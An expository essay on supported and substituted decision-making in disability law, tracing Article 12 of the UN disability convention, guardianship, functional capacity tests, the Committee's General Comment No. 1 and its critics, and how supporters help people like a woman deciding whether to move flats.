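# Supported and substituted decision-making, and AI as a decision supporter

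## Legal capacity, guardianship and Article 12

In supported decision-making, a person makes a decision with help they accept, and the decision is legally their own. In substituted decision-making, someone else's decision replaces the person's, as when a court-appointed guardian sells the house of a man with dementia. Both terms belong to disability law, where the dispute over them centres on Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (the Convention), which the General Assembly adopted in December 2006. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and states must give them access to the support they may need to use it. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the UN expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted the article as forbidding substituted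 decisions based on a person's poor decision-making skills. Many states, doctors and legal scholars disagree with this interpretation.

The same problem arises outside disability law. Enhancement is an intervention meant to raise a person's abilities beyond what treating an illness or injury requires. Examples include a healthy student taking a stimulant to study longer and someone getting an implant to improve an ordinary memory. If an AI system helps a person decide about enhancement, should it only support the choice, or may it sometimes make the choice for them? Article 12 doesn't mention enhancement or AI, but the people debating it have spent some twenty years working out what it means to help someone decide without deciding for them.

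### Legal capacity and mental capacity

Legal capacity has two parts. Legal standing is the ability to hold rights and duties. A person with standing can have a birth certificate, a passport and a place on the electoral roll. Legal agency is the power to act on those rights in ways the law recognises, so that a signature on a lease creates a tenancy and a refusal of surgery binds the surgeon. The Committee holds that every human being has both and that they cannot be separated. Legislators have often separated them, and disabled people have usually lost agency rather than standing. For example, a country's law may allow a woman with an intellectual disability to own a flat but treat her sale of it as void.

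Legal capacity has no internationally agreed definition, as Series and Nilsson (2018) note in their legal commentary, *Article 12 CRPD*. Lawyers tend to explain it through standard examples such as making a contract, marrying, voting and consenting to medical treatment. How much of ordinary life it covers depends on the country. In England and Wales, capacity law may apply to decisions about when a person gets up and what they eat. Disabled people are not the only group to have lacked legal capacity. In many countries, a married woman could not own property or borrow money without her husband's consent, a condition that the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called "civil death".

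Mental capacity, unlike legal capacity, refers to a person's decision-making skills. These vary between people, and in the same person they vary with the decision and the circumstances. A patient whose heart medication has made him delirious may be unable to follow a conversation on Tuesday but able to run his business on Friday. His mental capacity affects his legal capacity only if the law links the two. Almost all legal systems do so in some form, and the dispute over Article 12 is largely about whether it allows them to.

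### Guardianship

Guardianship is the best-known form of substituted decision-making. An authority, often a court, finds that a person lacks capacity and transfers their power to make some or all decisions to another individual or sometimes an organisation. Latimier (2023) describes it this way in *Legal Capacity and Supported Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis on pilot schemes for support. The person need not agree to the appointment. The guardian's title varies by country (curator, deputy, conservator). A court or medical team may also make decisions for someone without a guardian.

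Under plenary guardianship, the person loses agency in nearly every area of life. Catalina Devandas Aguilar, then the UN's independent expert on disability rights, wrote in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities* (2017) that people under guardianship lose control of everything from entering into contracts to choosing where and with whom they live. Ireland's wardship system, based on an 1871 statute concerning "persons of unsound mind", was a form of plenary guardianship. According to *Realising Article 12 of the UN Convention*, a paper from the National Disability Authority, the Irish state's advisory body on disability, a ward lost all legal capacity, whatever the decision. The law did not require periodic review of the order. Ireland's parliament passed an act in 2015 to end wardship.

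Partial guardianship covers only certain matters, such as money or medical treatment, and leaves the person to make their other decisions. Australian and Canadian reformers moved towards it in the 1970s and 1980s by replacing complete loss of capacity with restrictions on particular decisions, adding regular reviews, and making the appointment of a guardian a last resort. Partial guardianship is milder than full guardianship, but its effect on the person depends a good deal on which decisions the court takes away. Even a restriction limited to marriage or parenting may remove what matters most to them.

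Latimier cites an estimate, now more than ten years old, that about one million people in the countries of the Council of Europe are deprived of legal capacity. A campaigning organisation published national rates in 2013 that ranged from 48 people per 100,000 in Ireland to 596 in Hungary. Governments do not always hold such figures, so comparisons between countries are rough, but disability alone could hardly explain a gap that large, and law and custom must account for much of it. Other people lose agency without any order. Devandas Aguilar observed that in many countries people commonly assume that a disabled adult has no legal capacity or needs a third person to validate what they do.

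### Three grounds for removing agency

Legislators and courts have used three kinds of reason for taking agency away. One is the status approach, in which a label is enough to justify removing a person's agency. For example, a law might bar every detained psychiatric patient from making some decision, whether or not the particular patient could make it well.

Under the outcome approach, people can be judged unable to decide because of the decision they make. For example, if a woman refuses an operation that her doctors think plainly sensible, they treat the refusal as proof that she cannot decide, although nobody would have questioned her capacity if she had agreed.

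The functional approach focuses on how the person decides. Its most influential version is in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, under which a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate the decision. Suppose an elderly man wants to sell his house. An assessor would ask whether he understands that he will have to live elsewhere, can remember this long enough to use it, can weigh it against the money, and can communicate his decision. He might fail this test for the sale but pass it the same afternoon for a decision about whom to visit.

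The functional test grew out of clinical tools for assessing consent to treatment, and legislators around the world have adopted versions of it. Series and Nilsson attribute its popularity to two beliefs. The first is that it respects autonomy, because the assessor examines how the person decides, not the merits of the decision. The second is that it does not discriminate, because anyone may fail it, including someone with a high fever. Philosophers have contested the first belief at length. An assessor who thinks a choice foolish may well conclude that the person has not weighed the information properly, which in effect applies the outcome approach. The second belief is hard to reconcile with the English act, which counts a failure only when an "impairment or disturbance in the functioning of the mind or brain" has caused it. Its drafters added that condition because they thought the functional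 test too hard to define and apply on its own. The Committee rejects all three approaches, including the functional one, as discriminatory.

### Best interests and substituted judgment

Under the best-interests standard, a substitute decision-maker chooses what they judge to be good for the person. The Irish courts applied this standard to wards, taking the standpoint of "a prudent, good and loving parent". Under the substituted-judgment standard, the decision-maker tries to choose what the person would have chosen. The Australian Law Reform Commission traces this standard to American health care and quotes the legal scholar Mary Donnelly's remark that those applying it have sometimes had "very limited evidence" of the patient's likely views.

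Suppose a man who has smoked happily for fifty years now has advanced dementia, and a guardian controls his money. A guardian acting in his best interests might well stop buying cigarettes, while one exercising substituted judgment would probably keep buying them. The two standards overlap more than this example suggests, because someone judging best interests may give weight to what the person would have wanted, as the Irish courts did. But they lead to different decisions often enough that the choice between them matters.

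The vocabulary here is a trap. Substituted *judgment* is a standard, an answer to the question of how a decision-maker should choose. Substituted *decision-making* is an arrangement, an answer to the question of whose decision counts. In ordinary usage the guardian who buys the cigarettes and the guardian who withholds them are both engaged in substituted decision-making, although only the first is exercising substituted judgment. (The Committee's own definition of substituted decision-making is narrower, and refers to best interests as well as to how the substitute gets the power.)

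### The text of Article 12

In the first of Article 12's five paragraphs, states "reaffirm" that disabled people have the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law. The wording comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A state that refused to register a disabled child's birth would breach this first paragraph.

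The central provision of Article 12 is its second paragraph, which requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". The only earlier UN human rights treaty to use the term "legal capacity" was the convention on discrimination against women, whose drafters were thinking of the legal position of wives.

Article 12(3) requires states to take "appropriate measures" to provide access to the support that disabled people "may require in exercising their legal capacity". It does not specify the form of support, which can range from a sign-language interpreter at the bank to a trusted friend who talks a decision through.

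The fourth paragraph, much the longest, is about safeguards against abuse, which must accompany "all measures that relate to the exercise of legal capacity". Such measures must:

- respect the person's rights, will and preferences;
- involve no undue influence and no conflict of interest;
- fit the person's situation and go no further than it requires;
- last as briefly as possible;
- undergo regular review by a court or another authority that is competent, independent and impartial.

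The safeguards must be proportional to the degree to which the measures affect the person's rights and interests. The drafters did not define "measures", which leaves open whether the term includes guardianship. Time limits and regular reviews suit guardianship better than a friend's advice, so those who think the article permits guardianship cite this paragraph. Their opponents cite the first item, which refers to what the person wants. The phrase "best interests" does not appear in Article 12.

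Article 12(5) requires states to ensure that disabled people have an equal right to own or inherit property, to control their own financial affairs, and to obtain bank loans, mortgages and other credit, and that nobody "arbitrarily" deprives them of their property. Series and Nilsson observe that the word "arbitrarily" implies that some deprivations could be lawful.

### Why the drafters left the question of substitutes open

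Earlier UN documents had accepted guardianship and tried to regulate it. A 1971 declaration described having a guardian as a right of people with intellectual disabilities. A committee of states negotiated the Convention in eight sessions between 2002 and 2006, and disabled people's organisations took an unusually large part. Many of these organisations negotiated together as the International Disability Caucus, which wanted to abolish substituted decision-making. Most governments that spoke on the point were willing to promote support but wanted to keep substitute decision-makers for exceptional cases. An early Canadian proposal would have let a tribunal appoint a "personal representative" for someone who could not exercise legal capacity even with support.

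The compromise emerged in January 2006. Rehabilitation International's *Daily summary of discussion at the seventh session* (2006) records that Canada presented a new text that did not mention substitute decision-makers, explaining that it meant to encourage supported decision-making without prohibiting substituted decision-making. New Zealand agreed that the treaty should neither endorse nor prohibit substituted decision-making. Australia objected that guardianship would exist for the foreseeable future and that the treaty should set minimum safeguards for it. The Caucus thought any such safeguards would lend guardianship legitimacy, but it could accept a treaty that did not mention guardianship.

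The Caucus's representatives had described support as ranging from zero to 100 per cent. The chair then asked them whether 100 per cent support was the same as substituted decision-making if the person took no part in the decision. They replied that under a support arrangement 100 per cent would become 99 and then 98 as the person's capacity grew, whereas guardianship did not allow for that. The chair was not sure that guardianship ruled this out. He had reason to be unsatisfied, because he had asked who decides today and they had described how an arrangement might develop over time.

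Article 12's fourth paragraph came out of informal talks. Amita Dhanda, a legal scholar who took part, recalls that a group of states merged safeguards written for guardianship with safeguards written for support, so that each delegation could read the text as it wished. Delegations still disagreed about what "legal capacity" meant. China had warned that if the term included the capacity to act, disabled people would bear the same criminal responsibility as everyone else. At the last session, a footnote appeared that would have limited the term in Arabic, Chinese and Russian to the capacity to hold rights. For a large part of the world, this would have kept legal standing but removed legal agency, the capacity to act on those rights.

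The footnote was removed on 5 December 2006, but Al Bayati (2006), in *Letter dated 5 December 2006 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, told the chair that the Arab states were joining the consensus on the understanding that legal capacity meant "the capacity of rights and not the capacity to act". Disabled Peoples International's *DPI Disability Convention Daily Update* (2006) reports that Finland, speaking for the European Union, replied with its own understanding that the treaty would be interpreted consistently in all the UN's languages. The delegates adopted the text the same afternoon.

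Researchers who have studied the negotiating record disagree about what it proves. One group, whose work Series and Nilsson summarise, found no state representative who had explicitly said that substituted decision-making should be abolished. Dhanda concedes that the article's wording does not prohibit it, but argues that the wording must be read together with the campaign that produced it. The National Disability Authority counts at least 14 states with reservations or declarations on Article 12, among them Canada, Australia, Norway and Ireland, which reserved the right to keep substituted decision-making "in appropriate circumstances". When the Committee announced in 2014 that the article required states to abolish the practice, it was trying to settle by interpretation a question the negotiators had agreed to leave unresolved.

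## What the Committee forbids, and whether its argument holds

The Committee tells states to abolish substituted decision-making, so much depends on what it means by the term. Its definition is in paragraph 27 of General Comment No. 1, which lists three features of the systems it has in mind:

- the law removes a person's legal capacity, even if only for a single decision;
- someone other than the person can appoint the substitute, and can do so against the person's will;
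- the substitute follows what they believe to be the person's objective best interests, and not the person's own will and preferences.

In 2014 the Committee joined these features with "and", so an arrangement had to have all three to meet the definition. On 26 January 2018 it published a one-paragraph correction, the *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018), which changed "and" to "or", so any one of the features is now enough.

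### Four arrangements under two definitions

Suppose a court declares a man incapable of managing his affairs and appoints his brother as plenary guardian, with a duty to act in his best interests. Both definitions cover this arrangement, because the man has lost his legal capacity, he had no say in the appointment, and his brother need not follow his wishes.

Suppose the court instead appoints a representative who must follow the man's wishes about his money, home and medical treatment. This arrangement meets the corrected definition because the court can still impose her on him, but it does not meet the original one because she does not base her decisions on his best interests.

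A healthy woman of sixty might sign a power of attorney that lets her daughter make decisions for her if she develops dementia, and requires the daughter to act in her best interests. Nobody imposed the daughter on her, so the original definition does not apply, but the best-interests duty brings the arrangement under the corrected one. This is awkward because the woman chose both the daughter and the standard. Still, if the mother refuses at eighty to move into a nursing home, the daughter can overrule her. The Committee wants to prevent that, even though the daughter is arguably doing what her mother asked by doing what she thinks best.

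Finally, neither definition covers an agreement between a man with an intellectual disability and a friend who will explain letters from the bank to him. The man signs everything himself and can end the agreement whenever he likes.

| Arrangement | Removes capacity? | Others can impose it? | Best interests? | 2014 definition ("and") | 2018 definition ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary guardian acting on best interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Substituted | Substituted |
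| Court-appointed representative bound by the person's wishes | Depends on the order | Yes | No | Not substituted | Substituted |
| Chosen attorney who must act in best interests | Depends on the document | No | Yes | Not substituted | Substituted |
| Revocable support agreement | No | No | No | Not substituted | Not substituted |

*CRPD corrections and updates*, on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, points out that the new wording covers a much wider group of laws, but accepts that it corrects a mistake and does not change the Committee's position. Paragraph 21 of the General Comment supports this, because there the Committee rejects the best-interests standard for all adults, however the substitute was appointed. The old wording was still in the literature two years after the correction, when De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the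 Rights of Persons*, joined the features with "and".

The corrected definition is too wide to work as a ban on its own. Bankruptcy meets it, since a court can take a bankrupt's assets out of his control and give them to a trustee he did not choose. Yet in paragraph 32 the Committee allows states to restrict legal capacity for bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, provided they do so on the same basis for everyone. In the Committee's view, guardianship is unlawful because it discriminates, so the Committee needs an argument to show that it does.

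### The argument

The Committee's case against linking legal capacity to mental capacity is in paragraphs 13 to 15 and 25. It has four steps:

1. Every human being has legal capacity, meaning both standing and agency, simply by being human.
2. Mental capacity is something else: a varying set of skills, which professionals assess in ways that depend on social and political context.
3. Functional tests are flawed, because authorities apply them to disabled people in a discriminatory way and because they presume to assess the inner workings of the human mind accurately.
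4. Therefore "perceived or actual deficits in mental capacity" cannot justify removing legal agency, and states must abolish every denial of legal capacity that discriminates on the basis of disability in purpose or effect.

By using the word "actual", the Committee accepts that some people do have trouble making decisions. It claims that the law should respond by supporting them, without restricting their agency.

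### Does everyone have legal agency?

Few people in this debate would deny anyone legal standing, so the dispute is over agency, the power to act. The Committee cites the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to argue that international law permits no exceptions to recognition as a person before the law, even in a public emergency. But the covenant's rule protects recognition as a person, and the delegates' dispute over the footnote on Arabic, Chinese and Russian was about whether that recognition includes the power to act.

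The Committee's exceptions also show that agency is not absolute. Besides bankrupts and convicted people, they include children, whose views are weighed under the Convention "in accordance with their age and maturity". So the universality of legal capacity supports a weaker rule, that a state limiting people's agency must use the same grounds for everyone. This rule still excludes the status approach, because only disabled people can have the diagnosis that triggers it.

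The Committee compares disability with sex, writing that states may not restrict a person's control of money or property because she is a woman, and that disability is no different. The comparison works well against blanket rules but less well against a test of understanding, because advanced dementia, unlike being a woman, often affects whether someone can understand the terms of a mortgage.

### What follows from the fact that skills vary

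Nobody disputes that decision-making skills vary. De Sabbata, writing about treatment decisions in dementia, describes people who seem lost one day and fully aware the next, so a finding of incapacity may need revising within a day. Others can suddenly explain what they want when someone moves them to a quieter room or asks the question more simply. The Committee writes that people's skills "naturally vary", but in the next paragraph it denies that mental capacity is a "naturally occurring phenomenon". Series and Nilsson suggest that the two statements can be reconciled if the variation is ordinary among human beings but the category of mental capacity is a social construction.

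Functional tests are based on the same observation, which is why an assessor tests a person for one decision at a time. Variation is a good reason to offer support before any assessment and to treat the result as provisional. But it does not show that a person who fails the test after receiving that support can make the decision.

### Do functional tests discriminate?

Discrimination can be direct or indirect. It is direct when a rule explicitly singles out a group for worse treatment. Under the English act, people can lose the power to decide only if their mind or brain is impaired or disturbed, and Series and Nilsson report that lawyers increasingly see this condition as direct discrimination. If two people are equally unable to weigh offers for their homes, one because of a brain injury and the other because she is infatuated with the buyer, only the first can lose the power to decide.

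The obvious fix is to drop that condition and apply the test to everybody. George Szmukler, a psychiatrist, and John Dawson, a legal scholar, proposed this in 2006 under the name "Fusion Law". *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections* (Szmukler and Bach, 2015) describes it as one statute covering all medical and social care, with no separate mental health law. Doctors could treat a person without consent only if the person's ability to make that decision was impaired, whether by schizophrenia, a head injury, an infection or a bad reaction to a drug. The treatment would also have to match the best interpretation of what the person would have chosen.

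This would give psychiatric patients rights that most of them lack today. In countries with well-developed health law, a patient with a physical illness who can make the decision may refuse life-saving treatment. A psychiatric patient who decides equally well may have no such right, because most mental health laws permit compulsion on the basis of a mental disorder and a risk of harm, whether or not the patient can decide. According to a figure Szmukler and Bach cite, patients with a serious mental illness committed 1.5 per cent of serious violent offences in England. Yet the authorities can detain people for risk alone only if they have a mental disorder. Szmukler and Bach conclude that preventive detention should apply to everyone if it is acceptable, and otherwise to no one.

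Supporters of the Committee reply that even a test applied to everybody would discriminate indirectly. Series and Nilsson, following the legal scholar Sandra Fredman, say a rule discriminates indirectly when it treats everyone alike, disproportionately excludes people with a protected characteristic, and has no acceptable justification. For example, the Czech Republic once used IQ tests to decide which children went to special schools. The tests sent a disproportionate number of Roma children there, and the European Court of Human Rights eventually accepted the figures as evidence of indirect discrimination.

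Capacity tests do affect people unequally. Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake, two of the main academic defenders of the Committee's interpretation, observe that almost everyone who loses legal capacity because of their perceived skills has a cognitive disability. This is partly due to prejudice. In the United Kingdom, some people with purely physical disabilities have been unable to vote because others assumed they were incompetent. It is also partly because people who depend on carers, unlike a banker gambling away his savings at home, make decisions in front of others who can start legal proceedings. Testing everyone would not remove the difference. If every couple applying for a marriage licence had to take a capacity test, people with mental disabilities would still fail more often, because clinicians designed such tests to detect patterns of thinking that are more common among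 them.

Defenders of a neutral test point out that people without disabilities would fail it too, such as "someone who has had too much to drink on a Saturday night". Series and Nilsson doubt that such examples will persuade opponents. The drinker regains his agency by the next day, whereas the campaign for Article 12 was about institutions, forced sterilisation and years under guardianship. These things so rarely happen to people without disabilities that it is hard to find a comparison group.

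That leaves justification, which is where I would expect a court to look, and where the Committee has least to offer.

An eyesight test for drivers disproportionately excludes blind people, but few would call it discrimination, because driving requires sight. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, defends functional tests similarly, arguing that they treat people differently in proportion to a real difference between their situations. The Committee's supporters can answer that a person can live a full life without driving, whereas almost every other right depends on legal agency, and that someone who finds decisions difficult needs help. This answer is strong wherever help is enough. But in these paragraphs the Committee goes straight from unequal effect to abolition without asking whether anything could justify the effect, which is the largest gap in its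 argument.

### Can anyone assess another person's mind?

The Committee's other complaint, that assessors presume to know the inner workings of the mind, is weaker. Dawson replies, in a passage De Sabbata quotes, that "virtually any sophisticated legal system" is full of mental concepts such as intention, knowledge and foresight. A jury that convicts someone of murder has decided what he intended. If a court cannot know enough about a woman's mind to find that she did not understand a contract, it is hard to see how a jury can know enough to convict someone of murder.

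Some of the Committee's supporters accept part of this consequence. In 2009 the UN's human rights office concluded that Article 12 requires states to abolish criminal defences based on mental or intellectual disability, such as insanity. Tina Minkowitz, a lawyer who helped negotiate the Convention for the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry, agrees, because she thinks legal capacity entails responsibility for one's acts. She would let disabled defendants rely on defences open to everyone, including duress and mistake, and would have courts treat unusual beliefs like any other beliefs. Her proposal removes the reference to disability, but a court hearing a plea of mistake would still have to inquire into the defendant's mind to find out what they believed.

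Something similar happens when supporters of the Committee's position try to define consent without a capacity test. Liz Brosnan and Flynn propose that consent is valid when a person has had the right information, is free from coercion and imbalances of power, and has expressed their will and preferences. They also seem to treat understanding as essential. Series and Nilsson infer that a refusal based on a misunderstanding might not count, which would bring back a minimal functional test of capacity.

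The Committee's argument is stronger if its complaint is about error. De Sabbata notes a high risk that capacity assessments give the wrong result. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, while under the English act an assessor only has to find incapacity more likely than not. The risk of error is a good reason to require stricter proof and to repeat the assessment after better support, but it gives no reason to think that one person can never know that another has failed to understand something.

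### The unconscious patient

Freeman, Kolappa, de Almeida and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, warned that the General Comment threatened disabled people's rights to health, justice, liberty and life. One of their examples is coma. Suppose a man who has had a severe cognitive disability since birth arrives at hospital unconscious and needs an operation within the hour. No support will enable him to consent. The Committee writes that doctors must get disabled patients' free and informed consent before any treatment, and that states may not let a substitute give it. Taken literally, this would bar the surgeon from operating.

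The Committee does not intend this. Where nobody can determine what a person wants, it allows others to act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. It also insists that the unconscious patient keeps his legal capacity. The Committee criticised Georgia for denying legal capacity to coma patients and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease, according to the International Disability Alliance's collection of its findings on Article 12, *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2023). It told Georgia to repeal all provisions that allow substitute decision-making "in any situation". Piers Gooding and Flynn suggest that a law could meet this demand and still let the surgeon operate by relying on the doctrine of necessity, which permits emergency action for someone who cannot consent. The surgeon would then have lawful authority without a court removing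 the patient's agency or appointing a guardian.

In this case the two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests, since both want the surgeon to operate. The critics add that somebody is plainly deciding for the patient and that the law should recognize this. Scott Kim, one of these critics, holds that people inevitably decide for others "whether we acknowledge this or not". The label matters because if the law treats the operation as a decision made for the patient, it can specify who may make that decision and how relatives can challenge it. It is less clear how anyone could appeal against a decision that officially belongs to the patient. But the Committee's supporters have reason to worry about a legal category of people who cannot decide, because such a category has rarely been limited to the unconscious.

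### People who refuse protection

The harder cases involve people who are conscious and refuse help. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist whom De Sabbata quotes, objects that nobody could overrule them under the Committee's interpretation. His examples include an elderly woman with dementia who can no longer look after herself but will not let anyone manage her money or her home, a man with major depression who intends to kill himself, and a psychotic man who will not eat because he believes that his food is poisoned.

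The Committee largely accepts this. It writes that states must respect disabled people's decisions at all times, including in a crisis, and that protection from undue influence must allow "the right to take risks and make mistakes". It says forced treatment violates the Convention and refers to empirical evidence that such treatment is ineffective, though it cites no studies. The World Psychiatric Association has asked the Committee to reconsider and to recognise the importance of protecting people with severe mental disorders when they cannot protect themselves.

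Flynn and Arstein-Kerslake have tried to provide some protection without referring to disability. They would let the state intervene proportionately in anyone's life when that person's life, health or safety is at risk of imminent and serious harm. A police officer could stop someone jumping from a high building. Doctors could not force-feed or medicate anyone, so the man who refuses food because he fears poison might starve.

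Two other defenders of universal legal capacity object to this proposal. Minkowitz sees no principle separating the bodily freedoms that the state may override from those that it may not. Amita Dhanda asks how the scheme differs from the system it is supposed to replace. Another difficulty is that a rule about harm also applies to mountaineers and hunger strikers. Officials would have to restrain them too or use their discretion to leave them alone, and how they used it might well depend on diagnosis. A functional test has an advantage here because it is based on how people reach their decisions, so it can distinguish the mountaineer from the man who thinks his soup is poisoned. Flynn (2019) nonetheless rejects such tests in *The rejection of capacity assessments in favor of respect for will*.

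Disabled people disagree about this. Series and Nilsson cite disability organisations and former psychiatric patients who support functional tests in mental health law. The activist Anne Plumb writes that "the issue for me is not intervention as such" but what the intervention is and what it leads to. People with dementia, who may be the largest group affected in industrialised countries, seem to have had little part in negotiating Article 12.

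### Substitutes as a last resort

Many critics of the Committee would therefore keep substitute decision-makers for cases in which support has failed. *Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights*, a book-length study of Article 12, argues that the article may sometimes require a substitute decision-maker. It starts from the principle that human rights are indivisible, meaning that each right depends on the others and that social rights such as health are as important as civil rights such as legal capacity. On this view, a state that protects a person's agency while she loses her health and safety has not respected her rights as a whole.

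One of the book's examples is Jess, who is 76 and has advanced dementia. She lives with her adult son on a property that has been in the family for generations. He keeps her in a locked laundry under the house to stop her wandering, and the police find her there malnourished and soiled. Jess does not object, and she has always favoured this son over her other children.

The Committee's defenders have a good reply to the first part of this story. Locking someone up and starving her is wrong whoever she is, and the police can rescue Jess without making any finding about her mental capacity. But someone must then decide where she will live. The Committee treats signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation as evidence of undue influence, and there may be none in Jess's case. If she asks to go home to her son, a supporter who simply follows her wishes sends her back to the man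 who neglected her. A supporter might instead point out that she used to be very house-proud and conclude that she would hate to live in filth. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it means the supporter has chosen which of Jess's wishes should count.

The principle of indivisibility does not establish which right should give way when two conflict, so it cannot show on its own that a substitute should decide for Jess. It does undermine the assumption that legal agency must always take priority. The best argument against allowing substitute decision-making as a last resort is the evidence from practice. Israel reformed its guardianship law in 2016, but the Committee reported 70,843 guardianship orders there in 2022 and only about 1,500 appointed supporters by May 2023. Some of the orders were older than the reform, and the courts' reviews did not cover those. Even so, a ratio of about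 47 orders to each supporter suggests that guardianship was not being used only as a last resort.

Others have looked for a position in between. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, wants English law to give more weight to will and preferences and to provide more support, but denies that states can or should abolish all substituted decision-making. *A Key, Not a Straitjacket* (2020) concerns psychiatric coercion and accepts a complete ban as the goal. It proposes interim laws with fixed deadlines and asks the Committee to reluctantly let states comply in stages. The Committee has so far ruled this out, holding in paragraph 30 of the General Comment that the rights in Article 12 apply from the moment a state ratifies the Convention.

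### What legal weight the interpretation has

The Convention gives the Committee limited powers. States report to it regularly on their compliance, and it responds with "suggestions and general recommendations". *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, an article on the General Comment, describes the document as highly general guidance that does not settle every controversy left over from the Convention's drafting, and notes that the Committee issued it because it thought states had generally misunderstood Article 12. A general comment is thus an expert body's interpretation of the treaty, and it does not bind states as the treaty does. Governments still have reason to take it seriously, since they created the Committee.

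How this affects individuals depends on the country. In many common-law countries, including the United Kingdom, a treaty becomes part of domestic law only when parliament legislates, although judges may use it to interpret other laws. If a state has joined an Optional Protocol, individuals can also complain to the Committee, which publishes its conclusions. Other UN bodies have moved towards the Committee's position. CHRUSP, which campaigns for the rights of users and survivors of psychiatry, quotes a resolution in which the Human Rights Council called on states to abandon practices that fail to respect people's "rights, autonomy, will and preferences" on an equal basis.

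State practice counts against the Committee's reading. Shortly after the negotiations, their chair said that differences over the translation of "legal capacity" would be resolved over time, depending on state practice. When Series and Nilsson wrote their commentary, no state had entirely abolished substitute decision-making.

A state ratifying the Convention can make an interpretive declaration, which records how it understands a provision, or a reservation, which excludes or changes the provision's legal effect for that state. Besides Canada, Australia and Norway, Series and Nilsson list the Netherlands, Poland, Egypt, Estonia and Singapore among the states that declared that Article 12 permits substitute decision-making, guardianship or the loss of legal capacity. Ireland, which ratified in 2018, made both a declaration and a reservation. It declared its understanding that the Convention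 allows others to make decisions for a person where this is necessary, lawful and subject to safeguards, and it reserved the right to allow such arrangements if Article 12 is found to require their elimination.

These statements are evidence that Article 12 is ambiguous. A government that was sure the article permitted guardianship would not need a reservation. The Australian Law Reform Commission thought Australia's declaration did more harm than good and recommended withdrawing it as the product of "conceptual confusion that is impeding reform".

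### The Committee's findings against states

The Committee has continued to apply its interpretation to states that reject it. *IDA's Compilation of CRPD Committee's Concluding Observations* (2025), from the International Disability Alliance, contains the Committee's findings from that year on nine states and the European Union. In all ten, the Committee referred to General Comment No. 1 and recommended supported decision-making.

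Finland had reformed its guardianship act and had a supported decision-making service. The Committee was still concerned about the large number of people under guardianship, and found the service's scope too narrow and its rules unclear. It asked Finland to eliminate every form of substitute decision-making and to extend the service beyond the disability legislation that governed it. It also warned about the 2000 Hague Convention on the protection of adults, under which countries recognise each other's protective measures, so a Finnish court might have to recognise a foreign guardianship. The Committee asked the European Union to stop trying to bring more member states into that treaty.

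Canada had entered a reservation, but the Committee still criticised substitute decision-making throughout the country. It argued that British Columbia's mental health act went further than even the reservation allowed, because the act deems patients to have consented to treatment. Its objection to Viet Nam's penal code recalls Dawson's point about mental concepts. The code treats disability as a mitigating circumstance, and the Committee thought this prevented disabled defendants from receiving due process and support. In the Dominican Republic, it found that banks classed blind customers as "illiterate" and made them bring witnesses, which denies them legal agency for reasons unrelated to their decision-making skills.

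The Committee has criticised states even after they reformed their laws. In 2023 it found that Germany's guardianship reform of 2021 had left some forms of substitute decision-making in place, and that Austria's law of 2018 still contained significant elements of it. The Committee also does not accept that a measure is support just because the state describes it that way. Azerbaijan's civil code provides for "patronage", which is supposed to help disabled people exercise their rights, but in 2024 the Committee classed it as substitute decision-making.

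## What support consists of and how well it works

A government can call almost any arrangement "support", as Azerbaijan's did with patronage, so it helps to look at what supporters do. They give the person information in a usable form, help them think through the options, help them form and express a preference, tell other people what the person has decided, and help carry out the decision.

Most people get help with decisions without calling it support. *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, 2021) quotes Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia. When an emergency commitment to hospital ran out, Saks could sign in as a voluntary patient or face a court hearing, and she thought she should fight the commitment in court. Only she could sign, but her father, a lawyer, strongly urged her to do so, because otherwise she would probably have to report the case whenever she applied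 to practise law. She now says he was "exactly right".

### Five tasks in one decision

Suppose Ruth, who is forty and has an intellectual disability, lives in a group home. A friend has asked her to share a rented flat nearer the café where she works.

Ruth first needs to know what she would be agreeing to. The tenancy agreement is twelve pages long, so a supporter might go through it with her using short sentences and photographs, explaining what rent is, who repairs the boiler and what happens if the friend moves out. Advisers think of this kind of help most readily. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (Craigie, Alley and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 pieces of guidance. Thirty-six made clear recommendations, and 30 of those advised putting information in a form the person can follow.

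Rewording a question can change what a person seems able to decide. Sinclair, Gersbach and colleagues (2019) interviewed Australians with dementia and their relatives for *A Real Bucket of Worms*. One mother described a lawyer who doubted that her son could understand an advance care directive. She asked her son instead whether he would want oxygen or a drip if he were ill in hospital, and he said he didn't want "any messing about".

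Next, Ruth has to compare the flat with staying where she is. Too many options can overwhelm people, so supporters often narrow the options. A man with dementia told Sinclair and colleagues that his partner picks two or three restaurants where he will cope, so he doesn't have to rule out the rest. But narrowing the options can also decide the outcome in advance. If Ruth's supporter thinks the flat is unsafe and leaves it off the list, Ruth can choose only among places her supporter approves of. She might learn more from a weekend in the flat than from any discussion, but only one of the 36 English documents recommends trying options out. Ten recommend allowing time for reflection.

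Ruth may then say yes to whoever asked her last. Supporters deal with this by asking again on another day and in different words. In the Australian study, a woman praised a friend who had waited for her husband's lucid periods and confirmed his wishes "three or four times". When someone doesn't speak, people who know them well rely on body language and on which foods, activities and companions the person keeps returning to. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making* (Casey, Trayer and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on adults with intellectual disabilities, also describes how this task goes wrong. Charles Antaki and his co-workers found support workers ignoring what residents suggested, steering them towards a particular answer, or offering a choice while already acting on one of the options.

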